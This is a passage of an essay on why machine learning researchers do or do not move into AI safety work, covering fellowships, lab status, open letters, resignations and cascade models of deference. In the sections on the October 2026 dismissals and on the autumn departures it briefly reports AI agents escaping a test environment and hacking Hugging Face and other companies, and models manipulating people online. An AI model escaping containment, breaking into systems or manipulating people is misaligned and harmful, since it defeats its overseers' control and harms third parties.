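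The answers about getting hired support the summary better when they are added together. Résumés, connections and references received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. Some respondents may have chosen several of these, so the mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people. None of the listed answers was about becoming convinced that AI risk matters, and only six people chose "other". The survey therefore shows how fellows thought MATS had helped their careers, but not how many changed their minds there.

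### Conversion rates and effects

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This conversion rate does not measure the programme's counterfactual effect, because some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway.

A fellowship can have a lower conversion rate than another but a larger effect. Suppose one fellowship admits 100 committed applicants, of whom 80 later work in safety, but 65 would have done so anyway. Another admits 100 people who are only curious, of whom 50 later work in safety, but 15 would have done so anyway. The second fellowship's conversion rate is 50% rather than 80%, but it adds 35 people to the field, compared with 15 for the first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, makes the similar point that less committed participants may be less likely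 to stay, but a programme has more room to influence them.

MATS's fellows are closer to the committed group. They agree with MATS about the risks, some apply more than once, and 30% of those who answered the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS also selects for research ability, which would help its fellows get safety jobs even without the fellowship.

Satisfied alumni are probably more willing to answer surveys, too. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni, including those who did not respond. The true share could have been as low as 36% if none of the others worked on alignment, or as high as 90% if all of them did. It was probably nearer the top of that range, since MATS alumni can easily find jobs in the field. MATS said at the time that it was also tracing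 where every former fellow worked, mostly from public information. Complete records would solve the problem of missing replies but would not show what fellows would have done without the program.

Asking people directly whether MATS made a difference provides only weak evidence. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" could apply to almost any paper. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off would be more reliable.

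For someone already convinced, a fellowship mostly makes the move easier. This may matter a great deal to the applicant but less to the field. If a laboratory has one vacancy and hires a fellow because of a mentor's reference, another candidate doesn't get the job. The field gains if the fellow does the work better than that candidate would have, or if the fellowship leads to new jobs, as Hobbhahn's did.

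Introductory reading groups have more opportunity to change minds because they can admit people who haven't decided whether to work on AI safety. MIT AI Alignment's programme requires no previous background, only curiosity and a willingness to engage with hard questions. Such a group should expect a much lower conversion rate than MATS, and organisers who try to raise it by admitting only committed students would lose most of the opportunity to change minds.

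### Experienced researchers

Most participants in these programmes are early in their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and finds that the field has plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations were hiring so selectively that promising candidates could not get hired. An experienced researcher who can work without supervision, or supervise others, should therefore be especially valuable.

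MATS has not obviously become better at attracting established researchers. In its 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a doctorate, which could be in any subject, and 40% had no degree above a bachelor's. Since then, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has risen slightly, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how someone with no machine learning experience on their résumé won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026. This is encouraging for beginners, but it may make the fellowship look like a step down to established researchers.

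Another fellowship, PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, had more senior fellows in 2024 than in 2023. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes one who moved to a research topic that suited his expertise and might later supervise doctoral students in AI safety. The organisers think he might not have changed topic without the fellowship. If they are right, one such fellow could matter more than several students, because he could take on students himself.

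Experienced machine learning researchers are easier to find among MATS's staff than among its fellows. Its research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their projects, include a former NASA researcher who applied machine learning to earth science and someone who spent six years building an AI research programme at a software company. A professor of AI at Lancaster University leads its residency programme. They can use their seniority immediately, whereas a fellow with the same background would have to compete with students for a mentor's attention. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* considers research managers particularly hard to find, and notes that they needn't be great researchers.

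At least one of these managers, Perusha, took the same sort of introductory course as the students. When she joined MATS, she had a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning and 18 years of experience as a senior software developer. She had moved into AI safety through an online alignment course, a part-time research programme called AI Safety Camp, and several hackathons. Her doctorate had already interested her in interpretability, so the course probably helped her act on an existing interest.

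## Laboratory status, open letters and public resignations

A machine learning researcher at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI can meet people who work on safety without taking a course or fellowship, since they may work on the next floor. Joining them may only require changing teams. Before asking for a transfer, the researcher can see how the company treats its safety staff, including whether anyone listens to them and how many chips they get. The researcher will have a harder time learning what colleagues privately think about the risks until some of them sign an open letter or resign publicly.

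### What gives a safety team status

The most visible sign of safety work's status in a laboratory is who does it. Chris Olah, who mentored Nanda at Anthropic, is one of the company's founders and leads its interpretability research, so a young researcher there can see that safety work doesn't have to limit a career. But a title gives little status without computing power. Experiments on large models need many expensive chips, and a team that has to wait for them publishes later and looks less able than it is.

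Safety work can bring a researcher more credit as an author. Someone who helps train a flagship model is one of many contributors and often can't publish the methods, because rivals would copy them. Safety researchers are more often free to publish, since part of their aim is for others to adopt their methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives other companies' adoption of published safety methods as one of the reasons for founding Anthropic.

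Influence over releases is a stricter test of a safety team's standing, because a delay costs money. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, they feared that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Being able to reach him so close to a release shows that the team had some standing. Respect from capabilities colleagues is harder to observe from outside. One sign would be that they ask the safety team for advice while still designing a system, not just for approval at the end.

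In the rule from the first section, good projects and enough chips improve fit ($F$), respect increases the approval a researcher expects ($A$), and an internal transfer keeps the cost of moving ($C$) low. All of these changes can happen without the researcher becoming more worried about AI.

### Researchers drawn by status

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to attract researchers, though not always to safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that this reputation had apparently drawn some top engineers, and cited Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI the year before. But Leike already worked on alignment, so joining Anthropic did not change his field.

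Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is promoting his own company's strategy and gives no figures, and rivals may have had other reasons to adopt the practice. Still, companies compete hard for researchers, and an investor in OpenAI told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep the best ones.

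Many of the people a careful company attracts will work on capabilities. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he considered Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. A researcher who has doubts about capabilities work can ease those doubts for a while by doing the same work for a more careful employer.

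John Schulman is a better example of someone moving towards safety. He co-founded OpenAI and worked mainly on reinforcement learning and on training the models behind ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and do hands-on research alongside people deeply engaged with it. He also said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so its low status there doesn't explain his departure. He left Anthropic about six months later and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. At Google DeepMind, the clearest case is Irpan's transfer from robotics, but he wrote much more about the risks and the research than about prestige.

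The largest documented move was a company reassignment and didn't depend on persuasion. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment and other safety projects.

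These employees count as having switched to safety only if it remains their main work, and some may return to their old teams when pretraining starts. They are in a similar position to a doctoral student whose advisor has replaced a robotics grant with an interpretability grant. Even so, 100 capabilities researchers will have spent weeks working beside safety colleagues on problems that suit their skills, which is far more contact than a retreat provides. The number who ask to stay would be a good measure of this contact's effect.

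### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Few safety teams had ever had as much formal status. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sutskever had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November, which may have reduced support for the team for reasons unrelated to its research.

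OpenAI continued to employ safety researchers, including Boaz Barak and, later, Gabriel Wu. But a capabilities researcher who had joined Superalignment in the autumn of 2023 would have lost the team and both its leaders within a year. Anyone considering a transfer after that would have reason to ask how much a team's status depends on one or two people, and whether the team has received the chips it was promised.

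### Three dismissals in October 2026

Later disputes at OpenAI were about how freely safety staff could work with outsiders. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager.

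OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

The three replied on 8 October, the same day as Bengio's letter, with a four-page letter of their own. They denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. Each had heard a different reason, or none they accepted:

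- Korbak said the company told him, verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said it accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT staff never finished the job.
- Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter described him as having taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

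Three different explanations could mean three separate breaches of the rules or a search for pretexts. Wang concedes that she had the access, but not that she misused it. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing the specific accusations.

The dismissals could discourage transfers even if OpenAI is right. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators regularly have to decide what to share, and they may lose their jobs over a mistake. Researchers who make training faster seldom face that risk. Wang went further and warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Nobody has published figures on whether fewer people moved to the safety teams afterwards.

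*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2 October 2026) describes some OpenAI researchers as nearly as influential as the chief executives in the debate on AI safety and regulation. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees claimed credit for moving the company towards supporting regulation, though Curi's sources said executives were also responding to political pressure.

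Curi attributes this power to the shortage of people who can push the frontier of AI. If that is correct, a capabilities researcher may have more influence over the company's safety policy before switching to safety than afterwards, because executives have a reason to listen to someone whose work they may need to meet a deadline.

### How many others have to act first

People often wait to see what others do before taking a risk. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must have acted before that person will. If 100 researchers are considering whether to sign a critical letter, their thresholds might be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to sign. Their two signatures are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 have signed.

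If the one researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still sign, but nobody else would sign second, so the letter would end with one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. An outsider would probably think that the first group was united and that the second had one malcontent, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

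In symbols, let $N(r)$ be the number of people whose thresholds are $r$ or lower, and $r_t$ the number who have signed after $t$ rounds. Then

$$r_{t+1} = N(r_t)$$

and the signing stops when $N(r) = r$. In the first group $N(r)$ is always one more than $r$ until everyone has signed. In the second, $N(0) = 1$ and $N(1) = 1$, so it stops at once.

The rule for moving can imply a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must have moved before a researcher does. The invented researcher in the first section needs more than 3 points of approval to move. If it all comes from colleagues who have already moved, and each adds half a point, the threshold is seven colleagues. For a similar researcher who finds moving one point less difficult, it is five. Neither has to change their mind about AI risk, whereas in an information cascade people copy others because they treat others' choices as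 evidence.

An outside event can start a chain that would otherwise have stopped. Suppose an alarming accident lowers every threshold in the second group by one. Two people now need only one predecessor, so they follow the first researcher. Their signatures bring in two more, and the chain continues until all 100 have signed. Neither the accident nor the influence would have been enough alone. If the accident were so alarming that every threshold fell to 0, all 100 would sign without influencing one another. They might still sign one after another over an afternoon, in an order that looked much like the chain's.

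The model leaves out several factors. A researcher may care more about what one manager does than about what 20 strangers do, and may not know who has already acted. The same person will also have a low threshold for signing a cautious letter and a very high one for resigning.

### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or promise to stop their own work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed too. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist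 Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

Most of the signatures appeared very quickly. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signatures, 82% of the later total. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The organisers had probably gathered many names in private beforehand, so a count of public signatures over time can't show who waited for whom. People could easily have influenced one another then, for instance if an organiser told a hesitant researcher that 200 colleagues had already agreed.

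Anonymous signatories made up 267 of the 1,134 (24%). They were willing to add to the total but not to let colleagues or employers see their names, even though several of the employers' leaders had signed. Anonymous signatures make a letter look safer to join, but researchers can't tell from them that someone on their own team is worried.

Schulman said he signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten people on a team may all be worried while each assumes the other nine are not. A private survey would reveal this only to their manager. If all ten sign a public list, each learns that the others are worried and that the others have learned this too. They can then raise the subject at a meeting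 without wondering who will think them odd.

Mowshowitz found the level of support itself encouraging. It is good evidence that many employees were willing to endorse a moderate request, which OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed. But once the chief executive has signed, signing may be the comfortable choice, so a signature is weak evidence of how alarmed someone is. The personal comments are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company would stop alone and that survival required coordination, and Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock. But only 70 people had left a comment on the first day, and they were probably among the most concerned.

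Nor did signing change anyone's job. Many signatories worked on capabilities in July and presumably continued to do so in August.

### Departures in autumn 2026

The departures that followed are easy to run together as one wave of researchers turning to safety.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Previous work | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late August | Joe Benton | Safety at Anthropic | Left to join METR |
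| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at Anthropic | Left the industry |
| By 15 September | Josh Engels | Safety at Google DeepMind | Left the company |
| By 1 October | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Safety at OpenAI | Dismissed |
| By 30 November | Over 100 Anthropic employees | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference | Reassigned to safety projects |

Only the reassigned Anthropic employees went from capabilities work to safety work. Benton changed employers within safety. Coxon gave up capabilities work, but according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry. Anthropic could hire someone to replace him on pretraining.

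Coxon announced his resignation on the evening of 8 September, California time. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Giving up the equity made his sincerity easier to believe, but it also reminded his colleagues how much they might lose by following him.

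Several people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's concerns. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that colleagues called his account "broadly accurate" and that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) describes a flood of messages inside the company.

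Other employees could learn from these endorsements what some colleagues thought, but not how many agreed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a substantial group at the leading companies shares views like Coxon's, though he isn't sure it is a majority. People who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post about it, especially once their chief executive had largely agreed with him.

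Coxon's resignation can't have prompted Benton to leave Anthropic, because Benton had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), dated 11 September, Benton says he had left two weeks earlier and had planned to write about it at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. If others do the same, public explanations will cluster much more than the decisions behind them. Engels's case is less clear. *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 15 September that he had recently left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. He may have decided to leave before Coxon posted anything.

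All of them had also lived through the same events that summer, some of which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped and hacked into other companies. Benton cites the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic models' manipulation of people on the internet as evidence that incidents were becoming more worrying. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon says his concern came from seeing first-hand how fast AI was improving.

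The cause of Amodei's response is just as hard to identify. Within days of the resignation, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He says he had become convinced over the previous few months, and gives faster progress since about that summer as one reason. Coxon may have prompted him to publish sooner, but Amodei had already signed the petition in July.

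Lambert compares earlier warnings about AI to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026 the ground had dried, and Coxon's ordinary-looking resignation caught fire. paddo counts 169 million views for Coxon's posts within five days, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, although Leike was far better known. In Granovetter's terms, earlier events had lowered many people's thresholds for joining in. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, and Lambert suspects that he asked advocacy groups to spread the word. These view counts do not measure how many machine learning researchers changed jobs.

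### Pressure to carry on

Having worried colleagues doesn't necessarily push anyone towards safety work. In the remark that Bengio later quoted, Coxon reported that colleagues were resigned to the race. Benton heard something similar from safety researchers, many of whom felt trapped because they thought they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

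The threshold model can describe this resignation. A hundred researchers might all prefer a slower pace and be ready to slow down if enough others did, yet all continue because nobody wants to go first. To an observer, they would look just like people content with the present speed. The same applies to companies, which is why the petition's signatories asked for an international effort.

Working with people who fear that AI could cause human extinction can also make it seem normal to carry on despite that fear. A new employee may hear a respected colleague put the chance of extinction above 10%, then see that colleague at work the next morning. This may make the new employee more worried and safety work seem more valuable, but it can also remove some of the disapproval attached to staying in capabilities research.

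Anthropic's staff resemble one another partly because of how the company hires. Axios advises anyone interviewing there to "get ready to talk morality". Some of the agreement among employees therefore existed before they met.

Lambert thinks the environment distorts people's judgement. He and his friends outside the two leading companies find that employees, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" and are out of touch. But he uses this to explain why they overestimate how fast AI will improve itself, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. If he is right, shared beliefs inside these companies could push some researchers into safety work for poor reasons. Coxon worries that people inside see the danger and get used to it, and both could be true of the same company. Lambert's evidence is mostly the impressions of his friends, who may also have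 picked up their views from one another.

### Joe Carlsmith and the case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction from Benton. A philosopher by training, he spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on AI systems that seek power and on systems that might deceive the people training them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would join Anthropic in mid-November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the "constitution" that sets out how it should behave. He was already working in AI safety, but a capabilities researcher deciding whether to transfer or resign faces much the same question about what they can achieve from inside a laboratory.

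His new job shows the main attraction of working at a lab, since anyone can write a better constitution for Claude but only Anthropic can train Claude on it. Other safety work depends on access to the newest models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic's safety effort would have to achieve, treats access to frontier technology as a condition for much of that work. The safety staff could give the February 2025 warning about bioweapons before the release because they knew what was about to come out. Outside critics would probably have learned of the problem too late.

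*The Checklist* also counts a botched pretraining run as a danger to safety work, because the company would lose its place at the frontier. This makes it easy for capabilities researchers to see their own jobs as contributing to safety. Someone who believes that has little reason to switch, even if they find every argument about AI risk convincing.

The case for staying also depends on whether the company could replace the person. A capabilities researcher may argue that leaving would achieve nothing because someone else would do the same work, while a safety researcher may argue that leaving would do harm because nobody else would do the work as well. Either argument can be true, but a capabilities researcher who is that easy to replace also contributes little by staying, and could probably do more good on a safety team that is short of people with their skills.

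A researcher who stays can still resign later. Coxon's warning carried weight partly because he had trained models at two leading companies, and a researcher can resign with that effect only once. Someone who hopes to block a dangerous release next year might be right to wait. But the same reasoning will still apply the year after, when the researcher may have more equity to lose and be more used to the risk. Deciding beforehand what would make them leave, and telling a friend outside the company, would make it harder to keep postponing.

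Benton chose METR because he thinks the political will to restrain AI will be lacking as long as no one outside the companies can see the frontier. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. He gives up less access than he once would have, since Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But METR can only recommend changes to a model, while a safety team inside the company may be able to make them. Scott Alexander's objection to mass resignations applies more strongly to people on such teams than to someone like Coxon, whose work was making the models more capable.

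Carlsmith also had an unusual protection against adopting his employer's views. Before joining Open Philanthropy, he had hoped for a chance to "really sit down and figure out" what he thought about AI, and he often meets people in the field who wish they had time to do the same. He got several years, and he published his reasoning so that readers who didn't trust him could check it. If his estimates of the danger fall after a few years at Anthropic, those readers can compare his new arguments with the old ones and judge whether he is responding to new evidence or only to his new colleagues' views.

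## Following others' judgment and reasoning for oneself

Carlsmith had several years to work out what he thought about AI risk. A machine learning researcher considering a move may have a few evenings, and will have to take some of the case on trust. Deference means adopting a conclusion because others hold it, without having checked the reasons. It can be sensible, but only if somebody did check them, and it helps to know roughly how many people did.

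### When a colleague's choice is evidence

A colleague's move to AI safety is evidence that the work matters only if the colleague would have been less likely to move if it didn't. Suppose a careful researcher has a 30% chance of moving if the case for safety work is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak. Seeing the researcher move should triple an observer's odds that the case is strong, raising a 50% probability to 75%. But if a safety team offered a better-paid job in the same city, and the researcher had a 30% chance of accepting it whether the case was strong or weak, the observer learns nothing about the case from the move.

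An observer usually can't see which term in the rule from the first section changed, and only $V_{\text{safety}}$ concerns the value of the work.

Even wholehearted work on an approach doesn't show that the researcher thinks it is likely to be right, as an example of Nanda's implies. In the example, ten good safety researchers each believe in a different approach. A newcomer might reasonably give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more done by picking one and fully adopting that person's views. An observer would see a devoted researcher and wouldn't guess that the newcomer gave the approach only a 10% chance.

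Colleagues who don't move into AI safety also provide evidence. A researcher impressed by three people who moved should ask how many others studied the same arguments and stayed. The comparison shouldn't include the whole department, since most of its members probably never studied those arguments.

### Independent and copied judgments

If several colleagues have reached the same view separately, their errors tend to cancel out. If they copied it from one another, asking more of them adds little. Clemen and Winkler worked out in 1985 how many independent experts a group of correlated ones is worth, according to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. In the simplest case, each of $n$ people makes an estimate with the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and $r$ is the average correlation between their judgments (strictly, between their errors, since people who agree because they are right do no harm).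 The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

With $m$ independent people it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twenty colleagues with $r = 0.5$ count as about 1.9 independent ones. A hundred would count as 1.98, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2. With $r = 0.1$, five colleagues count as 3.6. A researcher who wants a second opinion should therefore look for someone with different training and a different employer before asking more colleagues nearby.

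Nobody has measured $r$ for opinions about AI safety, but mentoring could make it high. Nanda thinks the point of a research mentor is to lend people a conceptual framework, which they gradually absorb and build on. Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. If all 50 now think interpretability is promising, their agreement amounts to fewer than 50 independent judgments.

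People's estimates can be correlated because of how the group was selected, even if nobody copied anyone else. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, then recommended memos by people central to that cluster. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, people who thought the risk was tiny were unlikely to be at the summit. The estimate could still be right, but highly correlated answers from 59 people provide far less evidence than 59 independent answers would.

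### How an information cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how copying can take over even when everyone is rational and wants only to be right. If the model is applied to moves into AI safety, researchers decide one at a time whether to move. Moving is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the answer is the same for everyone. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence.

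Priya decides first and follows her own evidence. Tom can work out what her evidence was from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose both of them move. Mei, who is next, knows that Priya's evidence favoured moving and that Tom's probably did. If her own evidence is against it, the chance that moving is right is still 53%, so she moves anyway. She would have moved whatever her evidence was, so Luis, who comes after her, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also moves, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If Priya and Tom had both stayed, everyone else would have stayed too. If one had moved and the other had stayed, their evidence would have cancelled out and Mei would have relied only on her own.

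Now suppose moving really is right. Priya and Tom both move with probability $0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.48$, where the 0.2 is the chance that Tom has contrary evidence and the coin sends him the right way. They both stay with probability $0.4 \times (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28$. In the remaining 24% of cases the process starts again with Mei and Luis. The chance of ending up in the right cascade is therefore

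$$\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.28} \approx 0.63$$

or, when private evidence is right with probability $p$,

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

The group settles on the right choice only about 63% of the time, hardly better than Priya did alone, because nearly all of its members' evidence goes unshared. If 101 researchers had each voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

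A well-informed leader can make this worse, which is a concern in a field where so many people watch what Bengio and Hinton do. If Priya's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's, Tom copies her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him copies her too. If her evidence were slightly worse than theirs, Tom would follow his own, and the people after him would have two people's evidence to go on.

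### Where the model does not fit researchers

Unlike Luis, a real researcher can ask Priya and Tom why they moved, and might discover that Tom tossed a coin. Being able to ask makes a large difference in theory. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares the basic model with one in which people can see the evidence behind earlier choices. In the second model, evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right choice.

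Conversation is an imperfect way to learn the reasons for moving into AI safety. People may give the most respectable reason instead of the real one, whereas giving up a good job is hard to fake. People also copy each other's reasons, so hearing an argument from ten colleagues adds little to hearing it from one.

Researchers also keep getting new evidence. A cascade that thousands of people have joined still rests on the evidence of the first one or two, so a public signal weaker than one person's private evidence can break it. In one of the 1992 calculations, private evidence is right 75% of the time, and the group settles on the right choice 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten per 1,000 raises it to 98%. Machine learning researchers see new models several times a year, which give them good evidence of how fast AI is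 improving but much weaker evidence of whether a given kind of safety research will help.

People in experiments don't copy as faithfully as the model predicts, either. In one set of laboratory games with 40 players deciding in turn, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 rounds, because some players went against the crowd.

The model also makes moving too easy. Mei moves at 53% because being wrong would be equally bad for her either way, but a professor with a laboratory to run would want much better odds. Cascades of staying are therefore more likely than cascades of moving. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that Iowa farmers may have been in a cascade of staying in the 1930s, when they took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it. Machine learning researchers who ignored AI risk for years because nobody they respected was working on it may have been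 in one too. If so, the first few to move had to go against the crowd, though later movers may have been following others.

### Whose forecasts people adopt

Timelines, or forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, are easy to copy because they fit in a single number. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worried that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when they all stemmed from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, people would be overconfident.

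Clarke ran a survey that month asking users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second most and third most, and 91 replied. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, then of Open Philanthropy, and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions, so someone who consulted all three was not getting three independent forecasts.

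The number of respondents who named themselves looks encouraging, but each respondent decided what counted as an independent view. One reader of the results admitted that numbers from Cotra and Kokotajlo had strongly influenced even opinions that felt independent. People in these circles are also more impressed by someone who has their own view than by someone who borrows one. The survey was open to anyone on the two forums, not just established machine learning researchers, who may get their timelines from quite different people.

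### An expert without an opinion

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland, spent years trying to form her own view of AI risk and failed. She had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' experience in industry, and she helped run the country's effective altruism group. Hers is one of the rare accounts from someone who heard the arguments about AI risk but never switched to safety work.

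Hyvärinen's early scepticism about AI risk came partly from her professors. At university she and her fellow students "knew" that the real dangers were bias, surveillance and lost jobs, because that was what they had been taught. Later, people in the effective altruism group began deferring to her. One friend there told her they now took AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who understood AI, didn't seem to think it important. In fact she had been avoiding the question, telling herself that she didn't know enough, and her friend had mistaken her silence for an expert judgment.

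She then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made her take the risk less seriously, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which she liked much more. She also took an introductory course on AI safety. Afterwards she could explain why several easy solutions would fail, but she still wasn't convinced.

During the course she noticed that she had started talking as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, which used the right terms and referred to the right essays. Discussions changed this version's opinions but not her own intuitions. She had reasons to avoid deciding whether the risk was real, because either nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, or the movement she belonged to had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. She finally asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided the subject wasn't important. They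 said yes, and she concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion had come mainly from herself.

### Misjudging what the community thinks

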